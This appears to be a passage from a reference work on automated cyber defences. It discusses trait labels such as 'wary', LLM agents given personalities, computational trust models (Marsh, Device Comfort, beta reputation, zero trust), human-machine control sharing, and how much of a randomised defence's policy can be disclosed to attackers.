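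Even a perfectly accurate label may not improve the operator's predictions. If the defence isolated 95% of laptops when wary and 65% otherwise, the operator should predict isolation in both states and would be right 80% of the time with or without the label. The label would still help with planning, because the operator could expect ten large transfers to lead to nine or ten isolations when the defence was wary and six or seven otherwise.

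An accurate label also partly answers the employee's question about the two days. In the original example, if the defence was wary on Tuesday and not on Wednesday, the chance that it would isolate the laptop and then allow the transfer was 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. If it was wary on both days, the chance was only 9%. The change of state explains most of the difference, although the defence still chose its action at random each day.

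The label can also make some faults easier to find. Suppose an update lowers the isolation rate in the wary state from 90% to 70%. Without labels, the operator sees only a fall in the overall rate from 60% to 50%, which takes about 190 large transfers to detect by the earlier formula for a change of rate. With accurate labels, the operator can examine wary cases alone and needs about 24 of them, or roughly 48 transfers in all. If a fault instead made the defence wary too often, each label would still be correct, so an operator would notice the fault only by tracking how often the label appears.

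### Wishful names

The defence could show "state A" and "state B" instead of "wary" and "not wary" without changing the calculations. All of the gain comes from the information about the defence's state. The word "wary" is better than "state A" only if it helps operators remember or apply that information, and it can also mislead them.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that the program understands, which is what it was supposed to show. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that such names are still everywhere in AI and affect how broad people think a machine's abilities are. She makes the same criticism of benchmarks, which researchers often name after a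 broad skill, such as reading comprehension, even when the benchmark tests only a narrow version of it.

*Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (Kojukhov and Bovshover, 2026) proposes a defence made of several software agents. One part, called "meta-cognitive judgement", examines how uncertain the agents are, how far they disagree and what the rules permit. It then decides whether the defence should act, wait, gather more evidence or pass the case to a person. An engineer could call this part an authorisation check without changing what it does. The paper defines the term by the component's function, so a careful reader can find out what it covers. But an operator who sees only the word "judgement" on a screen might expect the software to realise that isolating the payroll server on payday is a bad idea, even if nobody has given it the payroll calendar.

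Trait names can also produce circular explanations. If "wary" only means that the defence isolates many laptops, saying that it isolated this one because it was wary explains nothing. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* discusses the same objection to traits in psychology. Researchers have usually responded either by trying to reduce traits to material causes, which has proved very difficult, or by conceding that traits explain nothing. The paper argues instead that a trait can explain behaviour without being reducible to anything material.

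Designers of a defence can use the first response much more easily than psychologists can. If the software stores a setting called "wary" that raises the isolation rate from 30% to 90%, then wariness is a cause of the isolation, and an engineer can check its value in the log. This supports the premise that designers can tie a trait to a real variable, at least in software with such a setting. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning may contain nothing that corresponds to "wary".

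Operators may misunderstand a trait's name even when it refers to a real variable. "Wary" could mean wary of intruders, and so quick to isolate laptops, or wary of disrupting people's work, and so slow to isolate them. An operator who took the word in the second sense would predict the opposite of what the defence usually does and be right only 20% of the time. If a third of operators read it that way, the group's average accuracy would fall to 60%, the same as with no label.

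Trait words may also make a random defence seem more consistent than it is. Miller describes research by Susskind and colleagues which found that people expect more consistency from an individual than from a group. An operator who thinks of the defence as one wary individual may therefore be surprised when it allows a large transfer, even though a defence that isolates 90% of laptops has an 88% chance of allowing at least one of twenty transfers. To convey this variation in human-like terms, it might be better to describe the defence as a panel of ten guards, nine of whom would isolate the laptop, with one chosen by lot to decide each case.

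*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human terms can be useful shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit and separates comparisons of function from claims about the abilities behind them. For a defence, the screen could show "Wary: isolates 9 in 10 large transfers (usual rate 3 in 10)". This takes one line and removes most of the ambiguity, although an operator who has read it may no longer need the word "wary".

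### Personality in language-model agents

Researchers have also given security software a personality on purpose. *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (Newsham and Prince, 2025) describes SANDMAN, a decoy system that uses language models to imitate employees on a fictitious network, so that intruders waste time there and reveal their methods. Real employees differ in temperament and don't repeat the same day, so personality and variation make the imitation more convincing.

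The experiment used 500 invented schedules for a working day, with tasks such as answering email, attending a meeting and having lunch. A language model chose which task to do next until it had finished them all. Newsham and Prince tested high and low versions of the five traits in a standard psychological model (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and a version with no personality. Each request that assigned a personality began with a line such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person", followed by a few typical characteristics.

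GPT-4o, the main model, shifted its tasks in the expected directions. When told to be conscientious, it moved work earlier in the day, and when told to be the opposite, it prioritised personal time, reading and social media. When told to be extraverted, it moved calls and meetings earlier. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its priorities much less.

These results show that a personality in the instructions can influence what a model does as well as how it writes. Newsham and Prince note that earlier studies mostly gave the models personality questionnaires, which measure only how a model describes itself. But the results above are average shifts over hundreds of schedules, and the paper does not report how often someone who knew the trait could predict the next task.

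Some of the other measures hardly distinguish between opposite traits. One is the longest run of tasks that the model left in their original order, scaled so that 1 means an unchanged schedule. GPT-4o averaged 0.56 with no personality, but only 0.12 to 0.14 with either an extraverted or an introverted one. Almost any personality seems to have made the model rearrange the day. A statistical test against the version without a personality therefore shows that the instruction had an effect, but not that the effect matched the trait.

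Newsham and Prince also did not show the schedules to attackers or other readers to see whether they found the behaviour convincing. They judged plausibility by comparing the shifts with what psychologists expect of each trait. A decoy's personality succeeds if it convinces an intruder that the decoy is a person, but an operator who supervises a real defence needs a trait model that improves their predictions.

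The experiment suggests a warning for teams that use language models to triage alerts. A team might tell its model to act as a cautious analyst and then describe it to operators as cautious without knowing whether the instruction worked. To find out, an engineer could run the same hundred alerts several times with and without the instruction and count how many the model closes. If it closed 40 on average without the instruction and 38 with it, the instruction would have made little difference and "cautious" would be misleading. If it closed 40 without the instruction and 15 with it, the team could put both figures in a trait model.

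### The missing test with operators

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether trait labels help security operators predict or supervise an automated defence. The studies of cars, robots and talking agents measure other things, and the 20-percentage-point gain in the wariness example is a calculation that assumes a reader who knows the rates and applies them perfectly.

A useful experiment would need at least three groups of operators. One would see no label, one would see "wary" and "not wary", and one would see "state A" and "state B" with the same definitions. Researchers would need the third group to tell whether any benefit came from the human-like words or only from the information they convey. A fourth group could see the current isolation rate as a number, which might work better than any label.

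The researchers should measure operators' actual predictions as well as their opinions. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) includes a questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "It is easy to follow what the system does". An operator could agree with that statement about a wary defence and still predict its next twenty actions badly. The test should also include a period when the label is out of date, to measure how long operators keep following it.

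## Trust as a value the system computes

Computer scientists have worked out trust in more detail than any other human-like trait. Researchers have published formulas that calculate a trust value from a device's record, and a defence can compare that value with a threshold before it acts. This machine trust is different from the operator's trust in the system, though some researchers call both "trust".

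### Marsh's formulas

Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), helped found the field. It distinguishes three kinds of trust that a software agent can have. Basic trust is how trusting the agent is in general. General trust is how much it trusts a particular agent. Situational trust is how much it trusts that agent in a particular kind of situation. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

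Each kind of trust is a number from −1, meaning complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh leaves out +1 because it would mean blind trust. Trust in his sense requires some consideration of the evidence, and blind trust involves none.

The agent calculates situational trust as

situational trust = U × I × T,

where U is the utility of the situation to the agent (from −1 to 1), I is its importance (from 0 to 1) and T is the agent's estimate of its general trust in the other. It then calculates how much trust it needs, which Marsh calls the cooperation threshold:

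threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × I.

The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. Suppose the laptop defence uses these formulas to decide whether to allow a 2 GB transfer. It sets the utility of the transfer at 0.9, its importance at 0.8 and its general trust in the laptop at 0.6, so its situational trust is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. If the risk is 0.4 and the laptop's competence to make the transfer safely is 0.8, the threshold is (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.4. The defence allows the transfer because 0.432 is above 0.4.

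Importance makes no difference to this decision because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The defence allows the transfer whenever U × T is greater than risk ÷ competence, so an operator who raised the importance setting to make the defence stricter would see no change. Importance matters only if it also affects one of the other quantities, as in Marsh's rule for estimating a stranger's competence, or if the designer uses an alternative threshold that Marsh suggests for urgent jobs.

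The thesis also defines three dispositions by how an agent estimates T from experience. An optimist takes the highest trust value it remembers, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. Suppose the defence remembers values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for the laptop, and risk ÷ competence is still 0.5.

| Disposition | Estimate of T | U × T | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.81 | Allow |
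| Realist | 0.6 | 0.54 | Allow |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.09 | Isolate |

Unlike most trait words, "pessimist" therefore has an exact meaning here. That meaning can also explain why the defence would isolate the laptop on Tuesday but allow the same transfer on Wednesday, although nobody had changed the laptop or the formula. If the 0.1 is the oldest value and drops out of the defence's memory overnight, the pessimist's estimate rises to 0.8 and U × T to 0.72.

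Marsh acknowledged the formulas' defects. Two negative numbers multiply to give a positive one, so a distrusted laptop (T = −0.5) making a harmful transfer (U = −0.5) would get positive situational trust. A revised threshold in the thesis, which adds T to competence before dividing, has worse defects. If competence is 0.8 and T is −0.8, the formula divides by zero. If competence is 0.3, T is −0.8, risk is 0.5 and importance is 1, the threshold is −1. A transfer with a utility of 0.9 then has a situational trust of −0.72, which is above the threshold, so the defence allows the transfer even though the laptop is incompetent and strongly distrusted.

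In the textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh (2021) returns to the simpler threshold, assumes that utility is positive and treats any negative threshold as zero. These changes fix the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide that a transfer has a utility of 0.9 and a risk of 0.4. An operator who wants to challenge the result has to challenge those judgements.

### Device Comfort and Foreground Trust

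Marsh, Briggs and colleagues later applied machine trust to mobile phones. In *Defining and Investigating Device Comfort* (2011), they proposed that a phone should use an enhanced notion of trust to judge its owner's actions in context. This produces a comfort level that falls when something seems wrong.

*Non-standards for Trust* (Marsh, Noël and colleagues, 2012) describes a broader idea called Foreground Trust. Devices reason about trust, but people still make their own decisions as they normally do, with the device's status as one more cue. Device Comfort applies this idea by showing the owner how comfortable the phone is.

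Bicakci, Esfandiari and Marsh (2014), in *Anomaly Detection for Mobile Device Comfort*, worked out how a phone could detect unusual use, which would be one of the inputs to its comfort level:

1. The phone records such things as the numbers its user calls and texts, the apps they open, the phone masts it connects to, and the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices nearby.
2. It divides the day into equal slices, such as six slices of four hours, and lists what it recorded in each.
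3. It compares each of today's slices with slices from about the same time on earlier days. For each type of record, the distance between two lists is 1 minus the number of items they share divided by the number of different items on the two lists together. The phone averages these distances.
4. It adds up the distances to the most similar earlier slices. If the total is above a set limit, it classes today's slice as unusual.

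Suppose the owner called Ann, Ben and the office last Monday afternoon, and today somebody uses the phone to call Ann and Carl. The two call lists share one name out of four, so the distance between them is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the lists of nearby Bluetooth devices are the same on both days, the distance between those lists is 0, and the average of the two distances is 0.375.

A policy would then determine what the phone does when its comfort is low. The phone could warn the owner or, in more serious cases, block the action, but Bicakci and colleagues left the policy to later work. Storer, Marsh and colleagues (2013), in *Encouraging second thoughts*, proposed on-screen widgets that show how comfortable the phone is with what its owner is about to do. Marsh (2021), in *Research and Ongoing Concerns*, gives examples of when this might help. A phone that has just made an emergency call might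 warn its distracted owner before they open a link. A phone might also react to a late-night post or an attempt to unlock it at a border crossing.

Bicakci and colleagues tested the detection method on existing records from two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of about 100 and 80 people. Phone calls and nearby Bluetooth devices were among the most useful records in both groups, while text-message contacts were less useful. The software also ran on two devices without slowing them noticeably, though it drained their batteries faster.

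The records contained no thefts, so the researchers treated each person in turn as the owner and everyone else as an attacker. They acknowledged that this may be unrealistic. A stranger with different friends and a different daily route is probably easier to detect than a colleague who picks up the phone from the owner's desk.

The test also did not show whether a comfort level helps the owner. Marsh, Basu and Dwyer conjecture in *Security enhancement with foreground trust, comfort, and ten commandments for real people* that these human-like concepts help people understand security better. But in 2021 Marsh still described comfort and Foreground Trust as "formally untested", although promising in informal use. By then, no user study had measured whether people understand "the phone is uncomfortable" better than an ordinary warning.

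A security operations centre also differs from a phone in who reads the message. A phone warns the same person whose behaviour it assesses, so an owner who has just borrowed a friend's car can ignore a warning about an odd route. An operator who reads that a defence is "uncomfortable" with an employee's laptop may not know what the employee is doing.

### Ten commandments for trust models

By 2012 Marsh thought that trust models were becoming too complicated for the people they were meant to help. With Natasha Dwyer and Anirban Basu he published eight "commandments" for designers, and later added two more. Marsh (2021), in *On Complexity*, explains all ten, which amount to the following:

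1. The model is for people.
2. The people who use it should be able to understand it, not just mathematics professors.
3. People should be able to monitor it and intervene.
4. It should not fail silently. When it fails or is uncertain, it should ask for input.
5. People should be able to configure it in depth, because designers should not assume that they know what is best for users.
6. People should be able to ask it questions.
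7. It should suit different time pressures, deciding quickly only when it has to.
8. It should allow for incomplete answers, so that people can reopen a case or change their minds.
9. Trust is a relationship that changes over time, so designers should not assume that tomorrow's context will match today's.
10. Designers should acknowledge risk from the start.

Some of these need adjusting for a company's defence, where the model's user is the operator, not the employee it scores. An employee who could configure the defence in detail could set it to allow a theft.

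Marsh accepts that some explanations should come after the action. A self-driving car should brake for a child first and explain later. He also allows that a complex system might only be able to give people an account that makes sense to them, since people are bad at explaining their own decisions too. Such an account might satisfy an employee, but it would mislead an engineer who needs to know what caused the isolation.

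Marsh's own later formulas somewhat conflict with the second commandment. The 2021 version can also account for regret and forgiveness. How fast an agent forgives another depends on how much each regrets the bad act, how important their relationship is, how much trust there was at the time, and how unforgiving the agent is. An operator who asked why a laptop's trust value had recovered by three o'clock would need all of these to follow the answer. Marsh presents the formulas as a starting point that designers can change, and defends the commandments by argument and example without testing them on users.

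### Counting good and bad acts

Many trust systems use a much simpler formula. If a device has done g good acts and b bad ones, its score is

(g + 1) ÷ (g + b + 2).

The added numbers mean that every device starts with one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act. The score is then the device's expected rate of good acts given its record, assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Audun Jøsang's Beta Reputation System, a well-known method for rating people and services online, works this way.

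This formula easily satisfies the second commandment, but not the fourth. The score doesn't show how much evidence the system has about each laptop. A laptop with 18 good acts and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, and one with 5 good acts and no bad ones scores 6/7, both of which round to 0.86.

| Record | Score | Chance that the true rate of good acts is below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.86 | 3% |
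| 5 good, none bad | 0.86 | 12% |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 0.50 | 97% |
| No acts yet | 0.50 | 70% |

The last two rows show the same problem in the middle of the scale. A score of 0.5 can mean that the laptop misbehaves half the time or that it is new and has no history. Marsh describes a similar ambiguity in his scale, where a trust value of zero may mean that the agent has no information, has not decided, or has chosen neither to trust nor to distrust. This is easy to fix because the system already stores the counts and can display them with the score. If the screen shows "0.86 (5 good, 0 bad)", the operator can see that the score is based on only five observations.

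A long record of good acts causes a different problem, because one bad act barely lowers the score. After 198 good acts and no bad ones, a laptop scores 199/200, or 0.995. If it then sends stolen files to a criminal, its score falls to 199/201, or 0.990. A defence that isolates laptops when they score below 0.7 would isolate this one only after 85 bad acts in a row.

People seem to adjust their trust much faster than the system does. Research that Marsh cites found that people reached their highest level of trust after two good experiences and their lowest after two or three bad ones. An operator who sees 0.990 after an obvious theft may therefore conclude that the software is broken, even though it calculated the value correctly.

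Designers can make the score respond faster by discounting old evidence. For example, the system could multiply both counts by 0.9 before adding each new act, so that an act counts for less as newer ones follow. The good count can then never exceed 10, however long the laptop behaves well.

| Record | Score without discounting | Score with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 198 good acts | 0.995 | 0.917 |
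| Then one bad act | 0.990 | 0.833 |
| Then two more bad acts | 0.980 | 0.691 |
| A new laptop's 10 bad acts, then 30 good ones | 0.738 | 0.892 |

Three bad acts now take the laptop below 0.7, but three false alarms in a row would do the same to an innocent one. Discounting also lets an intruder clean up a bad record by behaving well for a while, as the last row shows. And it makes a long good record look much like a short one, since a laptop with only 30 good acts would already score 0.914.

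If the system discounts past behaviour every day instead of after every act, a device with a good record loses trust while it is away. Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010), in *Trustworthy organic computing systems*, a paper on self-organising systems, note that trust between people also fades slowly when they stop dealing with each other. Suppose a laptop does one good act a day, and the system multiplies its counts by 0.9 every day. The laptop scores 0.917 after a long good record but only 0.68 after its owner's three-week holiday, so the defence would isolate it on the owner's first morning back.

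Another approach is to let trust rise slowly and fall fast, which Marsh suggests is closer to how people behave. A system might add 0.01 to a laptop's trust after each good act and subtract 0.1 after each bad one. This works only with a fairly accurate detector. If the detector wrongly marks more than one in 11 of a laptop's acts as bad, an innocent laptop loses trust faster than it gains it and eventually falls below any threshold. Marsh also points out that some acts are too serious to forget. A designer could let minor oddities fade but keep a confirmed theft at full weight.

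None of these changes gives the operator a reason for the score. Castelfranchi and Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, object to what they call a "mere quantitative and opaque view of trust". They describe trust as a structure of beliefs and goals from which an agent works out a degree of trust and an estimate of risk. For the laptop, those beliefs might include that its software is up to date and that its usual owner is using it. An operator could check each belief, but cannot check 0.86 without going back to the record. The disagreement is partly about what to display, because a system could compute a number and still keep the beliefs behind it.

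### When a good record is the wrong evidence

Counts of evidence rely on the everyday intuition that experience shows whom to trust. In *Qualitative Reasoning about Cyber Intrusions*, a paper from an AAAI workshop on AI for cyber security, Robertson, Cerys and colleagues (2017) argue that in self-adaptive security "most of these intuitions about trust are wrong". They give three reasons. A network that keeps changing its configuration may never use the same one twice, so no configuration builds up a record. Whether a computer is safe depends more on the attacker than on the computer. The attacker also keeps changing methods, so past attacks are weak evidence about the next one.

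Their alternative is to rank computers without scoring them. The main rule, contagion, is that if two computers are otherwise alike, the system puts more trust in the one that is more network connections away from a known attack. Other rules depend on the task, since a computer may have become unsafe for running a database but still be suitable for other work.

One of their examples has three computers, A, B and C, and three ways of dividing programs among them. When an attacker breaks into A, the system moves A's program to C. The other available plan would have run two programs on B, which the system trusts less than C under the contagion rule. An operator could follow this explanation of why the system chose C over B without seeing any numbers.

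Robertson and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation with 30 computers and a random attack at every step of a ten-step job. A network with 26% more resources than the minimum could avoid most of the attacks. But they assumed its sensors were always right, so the result is a best case. They acknowledge that the approach depends on the quality of the sensors' evidence.

Their objection applies strongly to a network that reconfigures itself every few minutes and less strongly to an office laptop, which may keep the same owner and job for years. A laptop's record still helps distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour. But that record describes its owner's conduct, so it becomes almost useless once a thief has the password.

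The paper also keeps more of the everyday idea of trust than its claim suggests. It explains task-dependent trust with one man who can keep a secret but not manage a budget, and another for whom the reverse is true. Marsh's example of the brother and the plane relies on the same intuition. Only the narrower intuition that a long good record makes betrayal unlikely fails.

A ranking can show which computer is the safest available, but not whether that computer is safe enough. Robertson and colleagues accept that a system sometimes needs an absolute measure to decide when to act immediately. Whether to isolate a laptop is that kind of decision, so an operator would need more than a ranking to make it.

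### Trust scores and zero trust

Many organisations now encounter trust computed by a machine through zero-trust access control. In older networks, a computer could often reach most services because it was inside the office network. A zero-trust system instead checks each request to use a service, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description.

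In the NIST design, a policy engine makes each decision using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. The inputs include the request, the user's identity and permissions, the state of the device, the requirements of the service and reports of current threats. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based one gives each input a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold for that service. Either kind can judge each request by itself or take the user's recent history into account.

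The name "zero trust" is slightly misleading, since a zero-trust system may continually compute trust values. Marsh connects the name with a trust value of zero, which a system could give to everyone until they ask to do something.

Suppose a company gives a weight of 0.4 to the user's identity, 0.3 to the health of the device and 0.3 to normal behaviour, and requires a total score of 0.7 for access to its customer database. A user who has proved their identity and is behaving normally scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, even if their laptop is infected and scores zero for health. The system would let the infected laptop in because full scores on the other two inputs make up for the zero. A criteria-based algorithm that required a healthy device would refuse it.

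The criteria-based algorithm is also easier to explain. "The laptop's disk encryption is off" tells the user what the problem is and how to fix it. When a score of 0.68 misses a threshold of 0.7, a small improvement in any input might have been enough, so the system has to choose which one to mention. But a score can take account of weak signs, such as an unusual time of day, that no sensible rule would treat as decisive.

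Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, object to how the whole industry uses the word "trust". They define it as relying on something without monitoring or controlling whether it does what is expected, and argue that "trust relationships are the root of vulnerabilities". For example, a programmer who assumes that users will enter a name of reasonable length has trusted them, and an attacker can break the program by entering a much longer one.

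They want designers to list these relationships first and then add controls to reduce them. To make the danger clear, they suggest replacing the word "trust" with "rely upon, and hence are vulnerable to attacks from". They think zero-trust architecture reduces some kinds of trust but does not replace this analysis. They also point out that two main documents describing zero trust never define "trust".

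Defenders of trust scores can reply that Singer and Bishop mean something else by trust. A trust score estimates how a device will behave, and the system can keep monitoring the device whatever the score. By Singer and Bishop's definition, a defence that monitors a laptop closely hardly trusts it, even if it gives the laptop a score of 0.99. Marsh's account of trust also includes risk from the start, so both sides agree that anyone who trusts is exposed to risk.

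The objection still applies in practice because a high score usually leads to fewer checks. If the company lets any laptop above 0.9 send files without inspection, the score has created trust in Singer and Bishop's sense. They add that reputation and past performance do not count when someone has coerced the trusted party, and a hijacked laptop is much like a coerced party. The company also relies on whatever produces the score, so an attacker who can add fake good acts to the record can get a high score without behaving well.

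Their substitution also helps keep operators from reading "The system trusts this laptop" as a recommendation to trust it too. Steghöfer and colleagues encourage this confusion by using a single definition of trust for both the dealings between a system's parts and its dealings with its users. A screen could instead show "18 of this laptop's last 20 transfers were normal. The defence will not inspect the next one." The operator would see both the evidence and the exposure without the word "trust".

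### Sharing control with an unpredictable defence

The systems described so far compute trust in the people and devices that a defence monitors. *A Human-Integrated Tool for Proactive and Reactive Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sequeira, Kanellopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2021) describes a tool that computes trust between the operator and the defence, and uses it to advise which of them should be in control. The tool also randomises deliberately, so it combines the two main subjects of this reference.

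The tool protects a simulated aircraft from an attacker who tries to interfere with the signals to the actuators, the devices that move the aircraft's control surfaces. The software can fly the aircraft with different combinations of actuators, which the paper calls modes. It uses a moving target defence, choosing a mode at random at regular intervals, and favouring some over others, so that the attacker cannot easily learn which is in use. When the software or the human detects an attack on a mode, the tool stops using that mode for a time.

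The human sees graphs of the aircraft's movements and the recent modes, and lights that show which actuators are active, available or suspended. The human can press a button to report a suspected attack, and use other controls to take over the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). A "Suggested Action" warning advises when to take control or give it back, but the human makes the final choice.

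The warnings depend on two numbers: the human's trust in the machine and the machine's trust in the human. The tool calculates both without asking the human anything. So despite its name, the first number is the software's estimate of what the human's trust ought to be, and the human's real attitude may be quite different.

The tool updates each number using a performance measure and an error rate for detecting attacks. The performance measures depend on who has been in control, not on how well anyone flies. At each update, the machine's measure rises by 7.5% of the remaining distance to its maximum if the machine is in control, and falls by 10% of the remaining distance to its minimum if the human is. Starting at 0.5, it reaches 0.77 after ten updates under machine control, or 0.17 after ten under human control. The human's measure depends only on their recent share of control and is highest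 when that share is 30%.

In a run with no attacks, the human received a red warning to take over because the machine's trust in them had fallen during a period of automatic control. This may be sensible if the aim is to keep the human in practice. But a human who read the warning as a sign of danger would look for a fault that did not exist.

Under the published equations, the first number, the human's supposed trust in the machine, rises when the machine makes more errors while in control. The rise has a purpose, since the tool treats a high value as overtrust and suggests that the human take over. But an operator who saw the graph climb would naturally think the machine was doing well, so "need for human control" would be a better name for the number.

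Despite these names, the design suggests a useful way to supervise a random defence. The human only has to decide who should be in control, and can judge this from the defence's errors over time without predicting or explaining each mode. A company could apply the same idea to the laptop defence, letting it isolate laptops by itself while it makes few mistakes. If its error rate rose, the operator would see a suggestion to approve each isolation in advance.

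The company would have more trouble measuring the errors. The aircraft tool generates the attacks itself, so its alarms can be checked against them immediately. A security team may need days to confirm that a transfer was theft, and may never be able to. Sequeira and colleagues demonstrated the tool only in simulation and left tests on real systems to future work.

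## What can be disclosed without helping an attacker

The aircraft tool shows the person overseeing it which modes the software has used recently but not which one comes next, because an attacker who knew the next mode could interfere with the right actuators. Similarly, on an office network, an attacker who has stolen an operator's password can read whatever is on the operator's screen, and the employee who asks why the defence isolated a laptop may be the attacker. Information that helps operators understand a defence can therefore also help attackers predict it.

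The conflict is narrower than that, because a company could disclose any of three things about a defence that randomises:

- The policy, such as a rule to isolate 80% of laptops that make large transfers.
- The current state, such as whether the defence is wary today, which changes those probabilities for a time.
- The next draw, which is the random number that will settle the next decision.

Operators need to know the policy so they can explain and check the defence, and knowing its state helps them predict what it will do. They rarely need to know the result of the next random draw, which is what an attacker most wants to know.

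### What each disclosure costs

In the two-server game, the company inspects the first server with probability 4/5 and loses 0.8 a day on average, whichever server the attacker chooses. Publishing the 4/5 doesn't hurt the company, because an attacker who reads it still gains an average of 0.8 from either server. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces "rock" will lose, but announcing an equal chance of rock, paper and scissors doesn't help the opponent.

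Publishing the result of each day's draw does help an attacker. An attacker who learns each morning which server the company will inspect can attack the other one without being caught, gaining 1 on four days in five and 4 on the fifth, an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 a day. The company would lose only 1 a day if it stopped randomising and always inspected the first server.

The harm from revealing the defence's state depends on how much the state changes the inspection probabilities. Suppose the defence is in its wary state half the time, and inspects the first server every day in that state and on 60% of other days. It still inspects that server 80% of the time on average. An attacker who can see the state attacks the second server on wary days, for an expected gain of 1, and the first server on other days, for an expected gain of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

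| What the attacker knows | Company's average daily loss |
|---|---|
| The policy only | 0.8 |
| The policy and the current state | 1.3 |
| The day's draw | 1.6 |

A label showing when the laptop defence is wary raised the operator's accuracy from 60% to 80%. But a thief who sees the same label can wait until the defence is not wary, which cuts the chance of isolation from 60% to 30%.

Attackers can sometimes work out a defence's current state from its policy. If the company publishes that its defence stays on alert for a day after any sign of an attack, an intruder who has just set off an alarm knows to wait. A defence with no randomness is the extreme case, because a thief who knows its risk threshold and how quickly its risk estimate falls can calculate when a transfer will go through. The two-server result therefore doesn't justify publishing every rule a defence uses.

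### When the assumptions fail

The result assumes the company has estimated the servers' values correctly. Suppose the first server is really worth 9, not 4. The company should then inspect it 90% of the time, which would limit the loss to 0.9 a day. If it publishes its 80% policy instead, the attacker will see that the first server is the better target and gain 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 a day. An attacker who did not know the policy and chose between the servers by tossing a coin would gain only 1.3.

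Secrecy would hide the mistake for a while. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that attackers are usually assumed to know the policy because a defender who acts every day gains a reputation for acting in a certain way. An attacker who expected inspections on 90% of days would need to observe about 85 days to notice that the true rate was 80%, according to the earlier formula for a change of rate.

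A company could try to learn the values by watching what attackers do, but attackers can mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can manipulate the methods defenders use to learn the best policy by responding untruthfully. The defender then normally ends up with a maximin strategy, which is best if the attacker always does whatever hurts the defender most.

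The attacker may also be less rational than the theory assumes. Always inspecting the first server does better than the mixed strategy against someone who tosses a coin each day, but only if the company keeps that policy secret.

An attacker's gain is seldom exactly the company's loss, because attackers have their own costs and aims. When the two differ, publishing a policy can help the defender. A thief who would gain £1,000 from a successful transfer and lose £2,000 if caught should stay away once the chance of isolation exceeds one in three. An 80% isolation rate would therefore deter this thief, but only if the thief knew about it.

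A defender often cannot tell whether attackers have studied its policy. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used software that randomises patrols and assumes attackers watch them before striking. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that for a large class of such problems, the best policy against an attacker who has seen it is also an equilibrium policy against one who has not, so the defender can use the same policy in both cases. But the result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as many network intruders can. It also assumes that the defender knows what the attacker values.

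There is also a case for more secrecy. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) argues that the standard model overestimates what attackers can observe, and studies defenders who disguise some of their resources.

### Attackers who ignore the odds

Game theory's predictions about published odds depend on attackers using those odds. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021) with an online game in which paid participants played employees stealing data from their company. On each of 100 turns, a player chose one of six computers to attack while two analysts watched one computer each. The screen showed what the player could win or lose on each computer and how often an analyst watched it, so the monitoring policy was public. In two of the three groups, the player might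 then see a warning that an analyst was watching the chosen computer. The player could attack anyway or withdraw and score zero.

The warning always appeared when an analyst was watching, and sometimes when nobody was. If m is the probability that an analyst is watching, the software gave a false warning on an unwatched computer with probability

(penalty × m ÷ reward) ÷ (1 − m).

For example, one computer had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and an m of 0.36, so the probability of a false warning was 0.36 ÷ 0.64, or about 56%. Half of that computer's warnings were true, so attacking after a warning gained nothing on average. The theory predicts that a rational attacker will withdraw after every warning.

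| Group | Players | Turns on which they attacked | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Warnings, some of them false | 98 | 79.4% | 33% |
| The same, with the share of false warnings shown | 96 | 81.1% | 33% |

After a warning, players attacked about 75% of the time. Telling them how often a computer's warnings were false made no significant difference. The warnings did protect some unwatched computers, which players attacked about 80% of the time instead of nearly always.

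Cranford and colleagues attribute the result to how people remember experience. In their computer model of a player, past expectations of success stay in memory alongside actual outcomes, so one loss does little to discourage the next attack. The model matched the players' behaviour closely. But part of the result has a simpler explanation. The designers had set the false warnings so that attacking after a warning was no worse on average than withdrawing, and total scores did not differ between the groups. The prediction of no attacks assumes that attackers withdraw when both choices are equally good on average.

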